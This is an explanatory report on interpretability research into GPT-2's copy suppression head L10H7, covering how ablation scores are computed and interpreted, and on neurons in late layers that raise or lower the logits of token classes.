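The copying head's rows are identical because its attention doesn't depend on the prediction. Similarly, a name mover attends to the right name before any prediction of that name exists. The copy suppression head scores highest on the diagonal in every row.

The two matrices together give the head's effect. Suppose that all four words occur once in the text and that earlier layers predict "love". Softmax turns the copy suppression head's scores of 5, 1, 2 and 0 into attention weights of about 93%, 2%, 5% and 1%. Weighting the columns of the output matrix by these amounts lowers the logit of "love" by 2.8 and that of "war" by only 0.1. If earlier layers predicted "war" instead, the same head would put 97% of its attention on "war" and lower its logit by 3.9.

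### Ruling out a duplicate-token head

The 95.72% is ambiguous because GPT-2 Small ties its embeddings. The vector for "the model is predicting *love*" is also the original embedding for "the current token is *love*", so a head that matched identical tokens might have a high diagonal in this matrix too. In practice, though, at the word "and" that head would attend to an earlier "and" instead of to "love".

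The control is to put the effective embedding on both sides, so that each row represents the current token and not the predicted one. If L10H7 were a matching head, its diagonal should be at least as prominent in this version. The invented example continues:

| Current token | Copying head | Copy suppression head | Duplicate-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 5, 0, 1, 0 |
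| war | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 0, 5, 0, 1 |
| peace | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 6, 0 |
| the | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 4 |

Now the duplicate-token head has its highest score on the diagonal in every row, while the copy suppression head does so only for "war".

McDougall and colleagues found the same contrast in real heads. The next table gives the median rank of the diagonal entry within its row, where 1 is the highest and a random ordering would give about 25,000. L3H0 is a duplicate-token head. The ranges cover slightly different versions of the embedding.

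| Head in GPT-2 Small | Row is the predicted token | Row is the current token |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | 64 to 79 |
| L3H0 | 1,910 to 1,937 | 2 |
| Name movers | 561 at best | 561 at best |

A rank between 64 and 79 is far better than chance, so L10H7 has some tendency to attend to copies of the current token, but this tendency is much too weak to explain a median rank of 1. The same analysis supports using MLP0's output to represent the source token. When the original embedding is used instead, with the predicted token still on the query side, L10H7's median rank worsens from 1 to 166, so someone who built the matrix from the original embeddings could miss much of the pattern.

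A negative output matrix is not enough to identify copy suppression. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) studied a small list-sorting model without MLP layers. Two of its heads attend to the same tokens, and one lowers the logits that the other raises. The paper calls this copy suppression because the weights look similar to those in GPT-2, but it notes that neither head receives the other's output. The suppressing head therefore cannot be reacting to the copying head's prediction. It offsets part of the copying whether or not the copying is excessive. Under the three-step definition, this is a different mechanism because the prediction does not determine where the head attends.

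### Words the head hardly suppresses

About 7,700 tokens, or 15% of the vocabulary, fall outside the 84.70%, and many of them are function words. The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least include "of", "that", "their", "as", "for", "the", "in", "to", "a" and the marker that separates documents. McDougall and colleagues also randomly sampled the unsuppressed tokens, using a different count that puts only 3,724 tokens, or 7.4% of the vocabulary, in that group. The sample contained words like "plainly", "utterly", "entire" and "Before", but few nouns.

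The explanation may lie partly in the length of the unembedding vectors, which tend to be shorter for function words than for the average token in GPT-2 Small. The entries in a token's row of the output matrix are proportional to this length, so a shorter vector makes the diagonal entry less likely to rank among the ten most negative in its column.

These words may also need less suppression. Most words become more likely to occur again once they have appeared in a text, so copying them in earlier layers can improve predictions. An occurrence of "the" is only weak evidence about whether "the" comes next, so there should be little mistaken copying to correct.

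The exceptions matter when testing a new head because function words make up a small part of the vocabulary but a large part of English text. A test that samples tokens from running text will therefore include far more function words than one that counts each vocabulary token once, and may make a real copy suppression head look weak. Reporting results for function words separately helps.

### Related forms of the same word

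L10H7 often lowers a related form of the source token more than the token itself. In 42% of the strongly attended pairs in real text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed but was not first. McDougall and colleagues found that in 90% of these cases the most suppressed token was a form of the same word. They counted tokens as related if they differed in capitalisation, a leading space or singular and plural, if they shared a root, or if one was a fragment of the other. (GPT-2 treats a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the same word without one.)

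| Text so far | Source token | Token lowered most | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "America's private prisons … the biggest private" | "prisons" | "prison" | a hyphen |
| "SteamVR (formerly known as OpenVR), Valve's alternate" | "VR" without a space | "VR" with a space | "reality" |
| "Berkeley to offer course … university of" | "keley" | "Berkeley" | "California" |
| "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully" | "Wrap" | "wrapping" | "sealing" |

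In the third example, the source is a fragment because GPT-2 splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when no space precedes it.

If the 42% and the earlier 78.24% refer to the same pairs, L10H7 suppresses the source token most in about 36% of them and a related form most in another 38%. The head then lowers some form of the attended word more than any other token in roughly three quarters of the pairs. A test that required the source token itself to rank first would count only about half of these.

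A head that suppresses one token will unavoidably suppress some related tokens too. Each head in GPT-2 Small writes into a space of only 64 dimensions, so it cannot lower 50,000 tokens independently, and related words tend to have similar unembedding directions. For L10H7, the unembedding directions of the source token and the related token it lowered most had an average cosine similarity of 0.520, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

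However, similarity alone would not normally make the head suppress a related token more than the original token. Suppose the head wrote the exact negative of the unembedding vector for "prisons". With a cosine similarity of 0.52 and vectors of equal length, the logit for "prison" would fall only 52% as much as the logit for "prisons". The "prison" vector would have to be almost twice as long as the "prisons" vector for its logit to fall more. McDougall and colleagues also concluded that similarity is only part of the explanation, and they suggested "semantic copy suppression" as a better name for what the head does.

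A reader's comment under *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper, suggests investigating this by breaking the token vectors down into separate features and checking whether the QK and OV circuits respond to the same ones. For example, the head might match two words by one shared feature but lower the logits of every word that has a broader feature. The semantic results so far don't rule this out, because they come mainly from what the head writes.

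### Where the running model departs from the test

The two matrices describe an idealised case where each position contains a single direction. The real residual stream at layer 10 contains much more, and McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's attention depends on the rest. They took the 5% of predictions where L10H7 helped most and, in each text, picked the two tokens it attended to most, excluding the start-of-text token. At each of these tokens, they replaced the vector from which the head computes its key with its projection onto the effective embedding, which keeps only the part of the vector along that direction.

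Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 in the intact model. The projection lowered it by a median of 0.09, and by 0.19 or more in a quarter of cases. The effective embedding therefore carries much, but not all, of the information that attracts attention.

They also tried a fuller description of the source token. They ran the model with each position able to attend only to itself and the start-of-text token, and took the residual stream just before L10H7. This vector still contains no information from the other words in the text, but it includes what the layers after MLP0 compute about the token. With this vector, the median drop in attention was 0.06 instead of 0.09. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from ignoring what the layers after MLP0 add about a token's identity. The rest presumably depends on context.

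The destination side raises a harder problem. The attention score is linear in the query-side vector q, so one can split q into a part along the unembedding direction of the attended token and a part perpendicular to it:

score = q∥ · (W_QK k) + q⊥ · (W_QK k)

Here k is the vector at the source position. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the parallel part, attention to the chosen tokens fell substantially in many cases. This suggests that the simple account is incomplete, because under it the first term would explain nearly all of the head's attention.

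The parallel and perpendicular parts tended to matter on the same predictions, which suggests that both contribute to copy suppression. If the perpendicular part instead reflected some unrelated reason for L10H7 to attend to tokens, there should be texts where keeping only the parallel part removes most of the attention and keeping only the perpendicular part removes almost none, but few such texts turned up.

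In the IOI task, L10H7 attends more to "Mary" than to the first "John". When this difference in score was split into contributions from earlier components, the largest came from the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 on the query side, combined with MLP0 on the source side. Copy suppression predicts this, since these two heads have already copied "Mary" into the residual stream. (The third name mover, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H7, so L10H7 cannot read its output.) But for both L9H6 and L9H9, the part of the output perpendicular to the unembedding direction of "Mary" contributed slightly more than the parallel part.

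A separate intervention confirms that the parallel part has its own effect. McDougall and colleagues added scaled copies of L9H9's output to the input from which the negative heads compute their queries. The heads attended more to "Mary" as the scale increased, even when the researchers added only the part along the unembedding direction for "Mary". A prediction of "Mary" is therefore enough to increase attention to that name, although the heads normally use other information as well.

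To measure how much of the head's behavior the parallel part can support, they recomputed all of the head's attention from unembedding directions alone and left its OV circuit intact. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence. They then allowed each source token to match predictions of its related forms and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which raised the figure to 61%. Related forms and differences between tokens therefore account for some of the gap, but the fitted numbers make the second version a less direct test of the original mechanism.

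In 57 of 6,000 cases, the approximation still differed from the real model by a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of those, the model attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think the approximation is missing cases of copy suppression there, not a separate function of the head. The perpendicular part might carry information about names, but they did not identify what it represents.

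## Measuring how much of a head's behaviour copy suppression explains

The weights of L10H7 show that it can lower the logit of almost any word it attends to, but not how much of its effect on ordinary text comes from copy suppression. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues checked a sample of real predictions for the three steps of copy suppression. They also removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

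### Three conditions on real text

For the sample, they mean-ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText and found the next-token predictions where this raised the loss most. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They sampled from this 5% and counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- The logit lens, applied just before L10H7, ranks a token that already appears in the text among the ten most likely next tokens.
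- That token is one of the two that L10H7 attends to most.
- It is also one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowers most.

In the sample, 80% of predictions met all three conditions. The first is easy to meet, since words like "the" occur in most texts and are often likely to come next. The other two are much harder to meet by chance, because only two positions qualify in a text that can have hundreds, and only ten tokens qualify in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

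However, the sample includes only predictions where the head helped a lot. The remaining 95% of predictions account for the other half of the head's benefit and include every prediction it makes worse. McDougall and colleagues don't report how often other heads meet the same conditions, so the 80% has no baseline.

McDougall and colleagues also compared the head's direct and indirect effects. In the version of their paper published in 2024, ablating the direct path from L10H7 to the logits raises the average loss by 0.0102, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by about 1% on every prediction. Ablating the indirect paths raises the loss by 0.0016, and up to half of that effect runs through L11H10, the other negative head. Most of the head's usefulness therefore comes from what it adds directly to the logits, which is the only part the second test covers.

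### Removing everything except copy suppression

The copy suppression-preserving ablation removes everything from the head's output except the part due to copy suppression. If copy suppression is all the head does, the model's predictions should stay the same.

At each destination position D, the procedure works as follows:

1. Split the head's output into one vector for each source position S, v(S) = A(D, S) · W_OV x(S).
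2. Apply the logit lens just before L10H7 to see how strongly the model predicts each source token as the next token at D. Keep the vectors from the 5% of source tokens with the highest probabilities, and replace all the others with their averages.
3. Project each vector that remains onto the unembedding direction of its own source token.
4. Keep the result if it points against that direction, which lowers the token's logit, and discard it if it points along it.

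If u(S) is the unembedding direction of the source token scaled to length 1, steps 3 and 4 replace v(S) with

min(0, v(S) · u(S)) · u(S)

Suppose "All's fair in love and" comes at the end of a 400-token text. At "and", step 2 keeps 20 source positions. One of them is "love", because earlier layers strongly predict it. Step 3 then reduces the 768-number vector from that position to a single number, its length along the "love" direction.

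The projection doesn't change how much that vector lowers the logit of "love", because the part it removes is perpendicular to W_U["love"]. But it changes the vector's effect on other tokens. If the head also raised the logit of "war" by writing along a separate direction, the projection would delete that effect.

### Turning the change into a score

To express the result as a percentage, McDougall and colleagues compare the preserving ablation with mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

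score = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those under the preserving ablation, and D_MA is the same average under mean ablation. A score of 100% means the preserving ablation leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% means it changes them as much as mean ablation does.

In the earlier three-word example, the head lowers the logit of "love" from 3 to 1, while "war" stays at 2 and "peace" at 0. Suppose the head's average output adds nothing to these logits, so mean ablation removes the full −2 from "love" and gives a KL divergence of 0.452. Suppose also that the preserving ablation keeps −1.5, because the other −0.5 came from positions outside the top 5%. The KL divergence is then 0.025, and the score is 1 − 0.025/0.452, or 94%. The table gives the score when the preserving ablation keeps other amounts.

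| Effect on "love" that the ablation keeps | KL divergence from the intact model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 0.249 | 45% |
| −1 | 0.106 | 76% |
| −1.5 | 0.025 | 94% |
| −2 | 0 | 100% |

Keeping half of the head's effect gives a score of 76%. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so halving the error cuts the divergence to about a quarter. By the same rule, a score of 76.9% corresponds to an error about 48% as large as the head's whole effect.

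The formula also averages the divergences before dividing them, so predictions where the head has a large effect dominate the score. Suppose the average covers the −1.5 case and a second prediction where both ablations give a KL divergence of 0.01. The preserving ablation keeps none of the head's effect on the second prediction, but the combined score is still 92%.

### The scores for L10H7

McDougall and colleagues ran the full procedure and each restriction on its own. They then sorted the predictions into 100 equal groups by how much mean-ablating the head changed the output.

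| What the ablation keeps | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything the head writes from the most strongly predicted source tokens | 95.2% |
| The suppression of each source token, from all positions | 81.1% |
| The suppression of the most strongly predicted source tokens only (the full procedure) | 76.9% |
| The full procedure, in the 1% of predictions where the head matters most | 88.1% |

The attention restriction alone lowers the score by 4.8 percentage points, and the output restriction alone by 18.9. Most of the full procedure's loss therefore comes from restricting what the head writes from the positions that are kept. Some of the lost effect may still be copy suppression in a broader sense. For example, when L10H7 attends to "prisons" and mainly lowers "prison", projecting onto the direction for "prisons" keeps only part of the drop in "prison". The scores don't measure how much of the 18.9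 points comes from related words.

The higher score in the top group means the description works best where the head has the largest effect. Together with the 80% from the sample, this is good evidence that the head's largest effects are mainly copy suppression. The description is less reliable for the many small adjustments the head makes elsewhere.

### Scoring by loss instead

McDougall and colleagues chose KL divergence because they wanted to know whether the mechanism reproduces the head's behavior, including the harmful part. They also calculated two versions of the score from the loss:

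net score = 1 − average(L_CSPA − L) / average(L_MA − L)

absolute score = 1 − average|L_CSPA − L| / average|L_MA − L|

Here L is the intact model's loss on a prediction, and L_CSPA and L_MA are the losses under the two ablations. L10H7 has a net score of 82% and an absolute score of 45%.

The net score is higher partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose mean-ablating a head raises the loss by 0.3 on one prediction and lowers it by 0.2 on another, while the preserving ablation raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The preserving ablation's changes average zero, so the net score is 100%. The absolute score is only 60%, because the sizes of those changes total 0.2, compared with 0.5 under mean ablation. The 82% is therefore evidence that copy suppression provides most of the head's average benefit, but it doesn't show that the ablation reproduces the head's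 effect on individual predictions.

Some of the gap between 76.9% and 45% comes from how the two scores are calculated. When the logits change slightly, the loss changes roughly in proportion, whereas KL divergence grows with the square of the change. In the three-word example, if each word comes next as often as the intact model predicts, keeping half of the head's effect scores 76% on KL divergence but only 56% on absolute loss. An absolute score of 45% means that the errors are 55% as large as the head's effect on the loss. That is close to the 48% implied by the KL score, although the comparison is rough because the two scores weight each prediction differently. On either measure, the ablation's errors are about half as large as the head's effect.

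McDougall and colleagues attribute the low absolute score mainly to a long tail of predictions where the head isn't very useful. In the 1% of predictions with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute score rises to 73.3%.

Their other explanation concerns unlikely tokens. If L10H7 lowers the logit of a token that already has a tiny probability, step 2 usually deletes that effect because it keeps only strongly predicted tokens. When that token is the correct one, the deletion changes the loss but hardly affects the KL divergence. In their data, predictions with almost no KL divergence and a noticeable change in loss were more common than the reverse. KL divergence therefore makes this ablation look better than it is. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they write that they had used KL divergence for many of their measurements without realising this.

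### Predictions that the head makes worse

The loss measurements also showed that L10H7 harms almost as many predictions as it helps. McDougall and colleagues found this surprising but saw a similar pattern in almost all the heads in layers 9 to 11. Most of these heads have a harmful direct effect on more than 25% of predictions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, harm most predictions even though their average effect is beneficial.

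Any head that moves probability between candidate words will sometimes move it away from the right one. In the three-word example, the head raises the loss whenever "love" is the next word. If the intact model's probabilities are accurate, this happens 24% of the time, yet the head still reduces the average loss by 0.45. A head can therefore make a large share of predictions worse and still be useful, and still be doing copy suppression.

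McDougall and colleagues drew their examples of copy suppression, such as the one about Adobe users, and the sample behind the 80% figure from predictions where the head helped. The harmful cases therefore change how one should read those examples. The 76.9% figure covers both helpful and harmful cases, because KL divergence rises whenever the ablation fails to reproduce an effect of the head.

### Other heads on the same test

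If the score measures copy suppression, heads that do something else should score much lower. McDougall and colleagues calculated the score for every head in layers 9 to 11, once keeping only the negative projections and once keeping the positive ones too. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads also scored above 50%.

This is a serious problem for reading 76.9% as a measure of copy suppression alone. Heads with other roles can apparently keep more than half of their effect under the same restrictions, so comparing L10H7's score with theirs is more informative than comparing it with zero. L10H7 has a clear but moderate lead. By the square rule, its score leaves an error about 48% as large as the head's effect, compared with about 71% for a score of 50%.

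Keeping the positive projections weakens the test further. A head that copies "Mary" writes along the unembedding direction for "Mary", so the test would then preserve that head's output too. Anyone scoring a new head should keep only the negative projections and report the scores of neighbouring heads for comparison.

The comparison may also favour L10H7 because the researchers developed the procedure on that head. According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they tried a version on OpenWebText, looked for cases that resembled copy suppression but that the ablation missed, and adjusted the procedure until they found no more. It has few numbers to tune, so it probably isn't fitted to particular texts, but they didn't refine it in the same way for any other head.

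In their 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues respond to other heads' high scores by pointing to a stricter test of L10H7's attention. In the 2024 version, they refer instead to ongoing experiments with a similar restriction, which they expect to recover less for other heads. Neither version gives results for those heads, so the objection remains unanswered.

### Where the head attends and why

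The earlier test, which rebuilt the head's attention from unembedding directions alone, is stricter. It preserved 25% of the head's effect, or 61% with related words and fitted corrections. These figures are best compared with the 95.2% from restricting attention, because both tests leave the head's output weights intact.

The large difference comes from how the two tests treat the attention weights. The attention restriction deletes the contributions of weakly predicted tokens but keeps the original weights on the rest, so if L10H7 attends to "love" partly because of other information in the residual stream, that attention is kept. In the stricter test, it is kept only if the unembedding directions are enough to produce it.

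The 95.2% therefore supports the claim that nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from tokens the model already predicts. It doesn't show that the predictions alone cause the head to attend to those tokens, and the 25% is evidence that they don't. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge they can't say exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they describe the head's query input as the main gap in their understanding. They had long believed this input was mostly the token's unembedding direction, because they had only run experiments that made this look true.

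They write that the 61% clearly shows L10H7 has other important functions, but they also argue that the worst failures are probably cases of copy suppression that the test missed. These interpretations are hard to reconcile, although each could be true of different predictions. The test can't distinguish other functions from missed copy suppression.

### What "explains 76.9%" means

The 2024 version leaves all these percentages unchanged. In both versions, McDougall and colleagues claim that copy suppression is "at least 76.9%" of the head's role on GPT-2 Small's training distribution. The figure is not a strict lower bound, because the ablation keeps attention that the simple account can't explain, and many other heads score above 50%. "At least" is reasonable insofar as the ablation also discards some real copy suppression, such as the lowering of related words and unlikely tokens.

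Later work supports the mechanism more than it supports the percentage of behaviour attributed to it. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), a reproducibility study of three earlier papers including the copy suppression paper, concludes that heads favouring a fact over a false statement in the prompt do so through general copy suppression. This agrees with the evidence from the "iPhone was developed by Google" prompts.

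On OpenWebText, keeping only the part of L10H7's direct output that suppresses strongly predicted tokens changes GPT-2 Small's predictions 23.1% as much, in average KL divergence, as mean-ablating all of that output. This result holds only when the attention weights come from the intact head. The reported 76.9% is 100% minus this figure. It isn't the share of predictions on which the head performs copy suppression, and the 23.1% doesn't measure the head's other functions. *All's Fair in Love and Love* applies the 76.9% figure to L10H7 and L11H10 together, but the copy suppression paper reports it only for L10H7.

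## Finding neurons that push down classes of tokens

Testing a head for copy suppression takes two matrices, each with an entry for every pair of tokens. A neuron always writes along the same vector, w_out, so testing it takes only a single list of about 50,000 numbers, one per token. But GPT-2 Medium, the 24-layer model that Gurnee and colleagues studied most closely, has 98,304 neurons, which is too many lists to read individually. They summarised each list with three statistics to find the neurons whose lists were worth reading.

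### Three statistics for each neuron

For a neuron with output vector w_out, the list is

d(t) = w_out · W_U[t], for every token t in the vocabulary

Multiplying d(t) by the neuron's activation and dividing by σ gives the direct effect on the logit of t. If w_out had no particular relation to the vocabulary, the values of d(t) would form roughly a bell curve. With μ as their mean and s as their standard deviation, the three statistics are

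variance = average of (d(t) − μ)²

skew = average of ((d(t) − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((d(t) − μ) / s)⁴

Cubing preserves the sign, so the skew is negative when the extreme values lie mostly below the mean. The fourth power gives extreme values so much weight that the kurtosis is high when a few tokens stand far away from all the others. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. (Some software subtracts 3 and reports the "excess" kurtosis, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.)

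| Type of neuron | What it does when its activation is positive | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a small set of tokens | High kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression | Lowers a small set of tokens | High kurtosis, negative skew |
| Partition | Raises one large group and lowers the rest | High variance |

Suppose a neuron lowers the logits of 300 of 50,000 tokens by 1 and doesn't change the rest. The mean effect is −0.006 and the standard deviation is 0.077, so each of the 300 tokens lies 12.87 standard deviations below the mean. These tokens make up 0.6% of the vocabulary, and the others are so close to the mean that they contribute almost nothing to the skew or kurtosis. The skew is therefore about 0.006 × (−12.87)³, or −12.8, and the kurtosis is about 0.006 × 12.87⁴, or 165.

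Now suppose a neuron raises half the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. Every token lies one standard deviation from the mean, so the skew is 0 and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. The variance is 1, compared with 0.006 for the first neuron.

Real neurons also change all the other logits a little. The next table shows the effect of adding random changes of different sizes to the neuron that lowers the logits of 300 tokens by 1.

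| Standard deviation of the random effects | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.8 | 165 |
| 0.1 | −2.9 | 26 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 5.7 |

In the last row, the neuron still lowers the 300 tokens by five times the typical size of its other effects, but its kurtosis is not far above that of a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues compared the skews of only those neurons in the last four layers with a kurtosis above 10, so they would have left this one out.

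Kurtosis also depends on the size of the class. With no random effects, a neuron that lowers a single token has a kurtosis of about 50,000, one that lowers 8.4% of the vocabulary has a kurtosis of 10, and one that lowers 21% has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a normal distribution. The test therefore detects neurons that act on a few tokens much more easily than neurons that act on a broad class. Variance helps detect some of the latter, but it also depends on the length of w_out. To compare neurons across layers, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the dot product with the cosine similarity between w_out and each unembedding direction, which removes the effect of both vectors' lengths. As a result, a neuron can pass the test even if its output is too weak to matter.

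### From outliers to a class

None of the three statistics shows whether the outlying tokens have anything in common. A neuron that lowers 300 random tokens would also have a skew of −12.8 and a kurtosis of 165. Gurnee and colleagues therefore labelled the tokens in the vocabulary with simple properties, such as whether a token contains a digit or is all in capitals. For each property they calculated how much of the variance in d(t) it explains:

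1 − [(1 − β) · var(d without the property) + β · var(d with the property)] / var(d)

Here β is the share of tokens that have the property. In the example without random effects, a property that covers exactly the 300 lowered tokens explains 100% of the variance. With random effects of 0.1 it explains 37%, and an unrelated property explains almost none.

This search found many neurons that act on a clear class of tokens. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 Medium lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Other neurons act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. The same class can have neurons of both types. For example, one neuron raises the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, and the neuron described at the start of the report lowers them. A partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. Since GPT-2 usually puts the space at the start of a word's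 first token, this neuron shifts probability between starting a new word and continuing the current one.

These roles are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on the same text in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. Only 1,253 neurons in the first model had close enough counterparts in the other four to count as universal. Almost all of the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

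### Where the two types occur

In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer onwards, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end of the network. GPT-2's tied embeddings might have produced this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

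Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted both types in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi (small Microsoft models) families. The density of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, while suppression neurons were densest in the final layers. The Phi models had the highest densities, with prediction neurons making up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%. These densities are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia.

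Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how far each layer's prediction was from the final one. The distance began to fall steeply where prediction neurons became common. It kept falling after they became less common, in some models even faster, so another mechanism must contribute in the last layers. Suppression neurons are an obvious candidate. Lad and colleagues suggest that these neurons remove leftover features and sharpen the prediction, but in some Pythia models the prediction becomes less certain in those layers, so suppression may also reduce overconfidence. The evidence is only that suppression neurons appear at the same depth as these changes, and the last layers contain many other neurons and heads.

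Both types are rare in the first half of a model for a simpler reason. The values of d(t) measure only a neuron's direct effect on the logits, and early neurons act mainly through later layers. An early neuron could help lower the logits of years by activating a suppression neuron in the last layer, without its own d(t) values having unusual skew or kurtosis.

### Promotion and suppression in MLP layers

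In 2022, Geva and colleagues argued that MLP layers "build predictions by promoting concepts in the vocabulary space". Gurnee and colleagues revised this claim for the late layers, which they say both promote and suppress concepts.

Whether a neuron suppresses some tokens or promotes the rest is partly a matter of description, because softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. Lowering the logits of 300 year tokens by 1 gives the same probabilities as raising those of the other 49,700 tokens by 1. Suppression is the simpler description when a neuron lowers a small, coherent class and leaves nearly everything else alone, since "every token that is not a year" is hardly a concept for the layer to promote. The choice is more arbitrary for partition neurons, where raising tokens with a leading space and lowering those without one are equally good descriptions of the same change.

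The original claim still fits the layers between the middle of the model and the last few, where prediction neurons are the more common type. But these figures count every neuron equally, no matter how often it fires, so they don't show how much of a late MLP layer's output is suppression.

### Why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the class they suppress, so a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to fire just before a year such as "1970". Their explanation is that these neurons fire when a token from the class is plausible but not certain.

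An example shows why this isn't a contradiction. Suppose a year could plausibly come next at 20,000 positions in a million-token text, and a suppression neuron fires at exactly those positions.

| | Next token is a year | Next token is not a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year plausible, neuron fires | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Year implausible, neuron silent | 980 | 979,020 |

The neuron fires before 89% of years but only 1.2% of other tokens, so it is about 74 times more likely to fire when a year comes next. Even so, the next token is not a year 60% of the time when it fires.

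A suppression neuron is useful only if the rest of the model tends to overestimate the probability of its class. If the true frequency of years at those positions is 40% but the earlier layers give them a total probability of 60%, lowering every year's logit by 0.81 corrects the error. If the earlier layers already give years 40%, the same reduction leaves only 23% and makes the predictions worse.

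One neuron would be enough for this, but Gurnee and colleagues found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class. They take this as evidence for an ensemble, in which each neuron contributes a rough estimate of whether a year comes next and the errors partly cancel. If m estimates are equally noisy, with error variance v and a correlation r between their errors, the error variance of their average is

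v · (r + (1 − r) / m)

If v is the variance of a single neuron's error, averaging ten neurons reduces the variance to 10% of v when their errors are independent, but only to 55% when the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The account therefore depends on the neurons' errors not being strongly correlated.

Gurnee and colleagues give other reasons a model might have several neurons that seem to do the same thing. Training penalised large weights, which can favour spreading a job over several neurons. Some neurons may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Others may fire together on common features but also respond to different rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons with nearly identical weights, which makes plain duplication less likely but is compatible with both the ensemble and rare-feature explanations.

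Lad and colleagues provide some further evidence from the suffix "-ing". They built a set of texts in which the next token was "ing" half the time, and took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons just before that token. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the suffix from the neurons' activations. Every probe that used several neurons was more accurate than every single-neuron probe, and some were more accurate than the model itself. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which fits the finding that such neurons fire when the class they suppress is likely.

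The probes show that the neurons carry partly different information, but the model may not combine it the way the probes do, because Lad and colleagues trained the probes with the right answers. Comparing the two also favours the probes, which chose between two options, while the model had to rank a whole vocabulary.

One could test the ensemble account more directly by measuring how strongly the neurons' activations correlate at positions where a year is plausible, separately for cases where a year follows and cases where it doesn't. High correlations within each group would mean the neurons share errors, which averaging can't remove. One could also shuffle a neuron's activations among those positions, which preserves its average effect but destroys its information about individual cases. If the loss stays the same, the neuron is only applying a fixed correction. Finally, ablating all the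 suppression neurons for years should make the model overestimate how often years occur, unless later components compensate.

### Gated neurons reverse their effect

The moment test works for GPT-2 because a strong activation there is always positive. Many newer models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. The activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x)

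Swish is a curve much like GPT-2's GeLU (Gemma uses GeLU itself). Since w_in · x can be negative, so can a strong activation. Suppose that w_out lowers the logit of "again" whenever the activation is positive:

| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Lowers it |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Raises it |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 | Raises it slightly |

The sign of the skew is also arbitrary in such a model. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change the neuron's effect, because the two minus signs cancel, but it turns a negative skew into a positive one. Doing this to every suppression neuron would make them all pass the test for prediction neurons without changing the model's outputs.

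*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) adapted the test by multiplying the skew by the cosine similarity between w_gate and w_in. When the gate is open, the activation is usually positive if these two input vectors point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite directions. The product doesn't change when the signs are reversed, but it provides little information when the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, as they are for most neurons in the 12 models the paper covers. Gerstner and Schütze describe the result as not very trustworthy.

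Their case studies of six neurons in OLMo-7B, a 32-layer open model, support this. They recorded each neuron's strongest activations on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data. The table shows each neuron's effect on its main token at its strongest activation. The last column gives the label from the adapted test.

| Neuron | Main token | Strongest activation | Effect on the main token | Label |
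|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | 13.75 | Raises it | Prediction |
| 28.9766 | well | 18.63 | Raises it | Prediction |
| 31.9634 | again | 5.12 | Lowers it | Prediction |
| 29.10900 | these | 12.79 | Raises it | Prediction |
| 30.10972 | when | −6.14 | Raises it | Prediction |
| 29.4180 | there | 14.41 | Raises it | Suppression |

The label is wrong for two of the six neurons. Gerstner and Schütze chose 29.4180 as the clearest suppression neuron in its group, but its strongest effect is raising "there" after "here or". Its two input vectors have a cosine similarity of only −0.03, so the negative sign that produced the label means almost nothing. For 31.9634 the similarity is −0.72, yet the neuron often has a positive activation and lowers "again" where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead".

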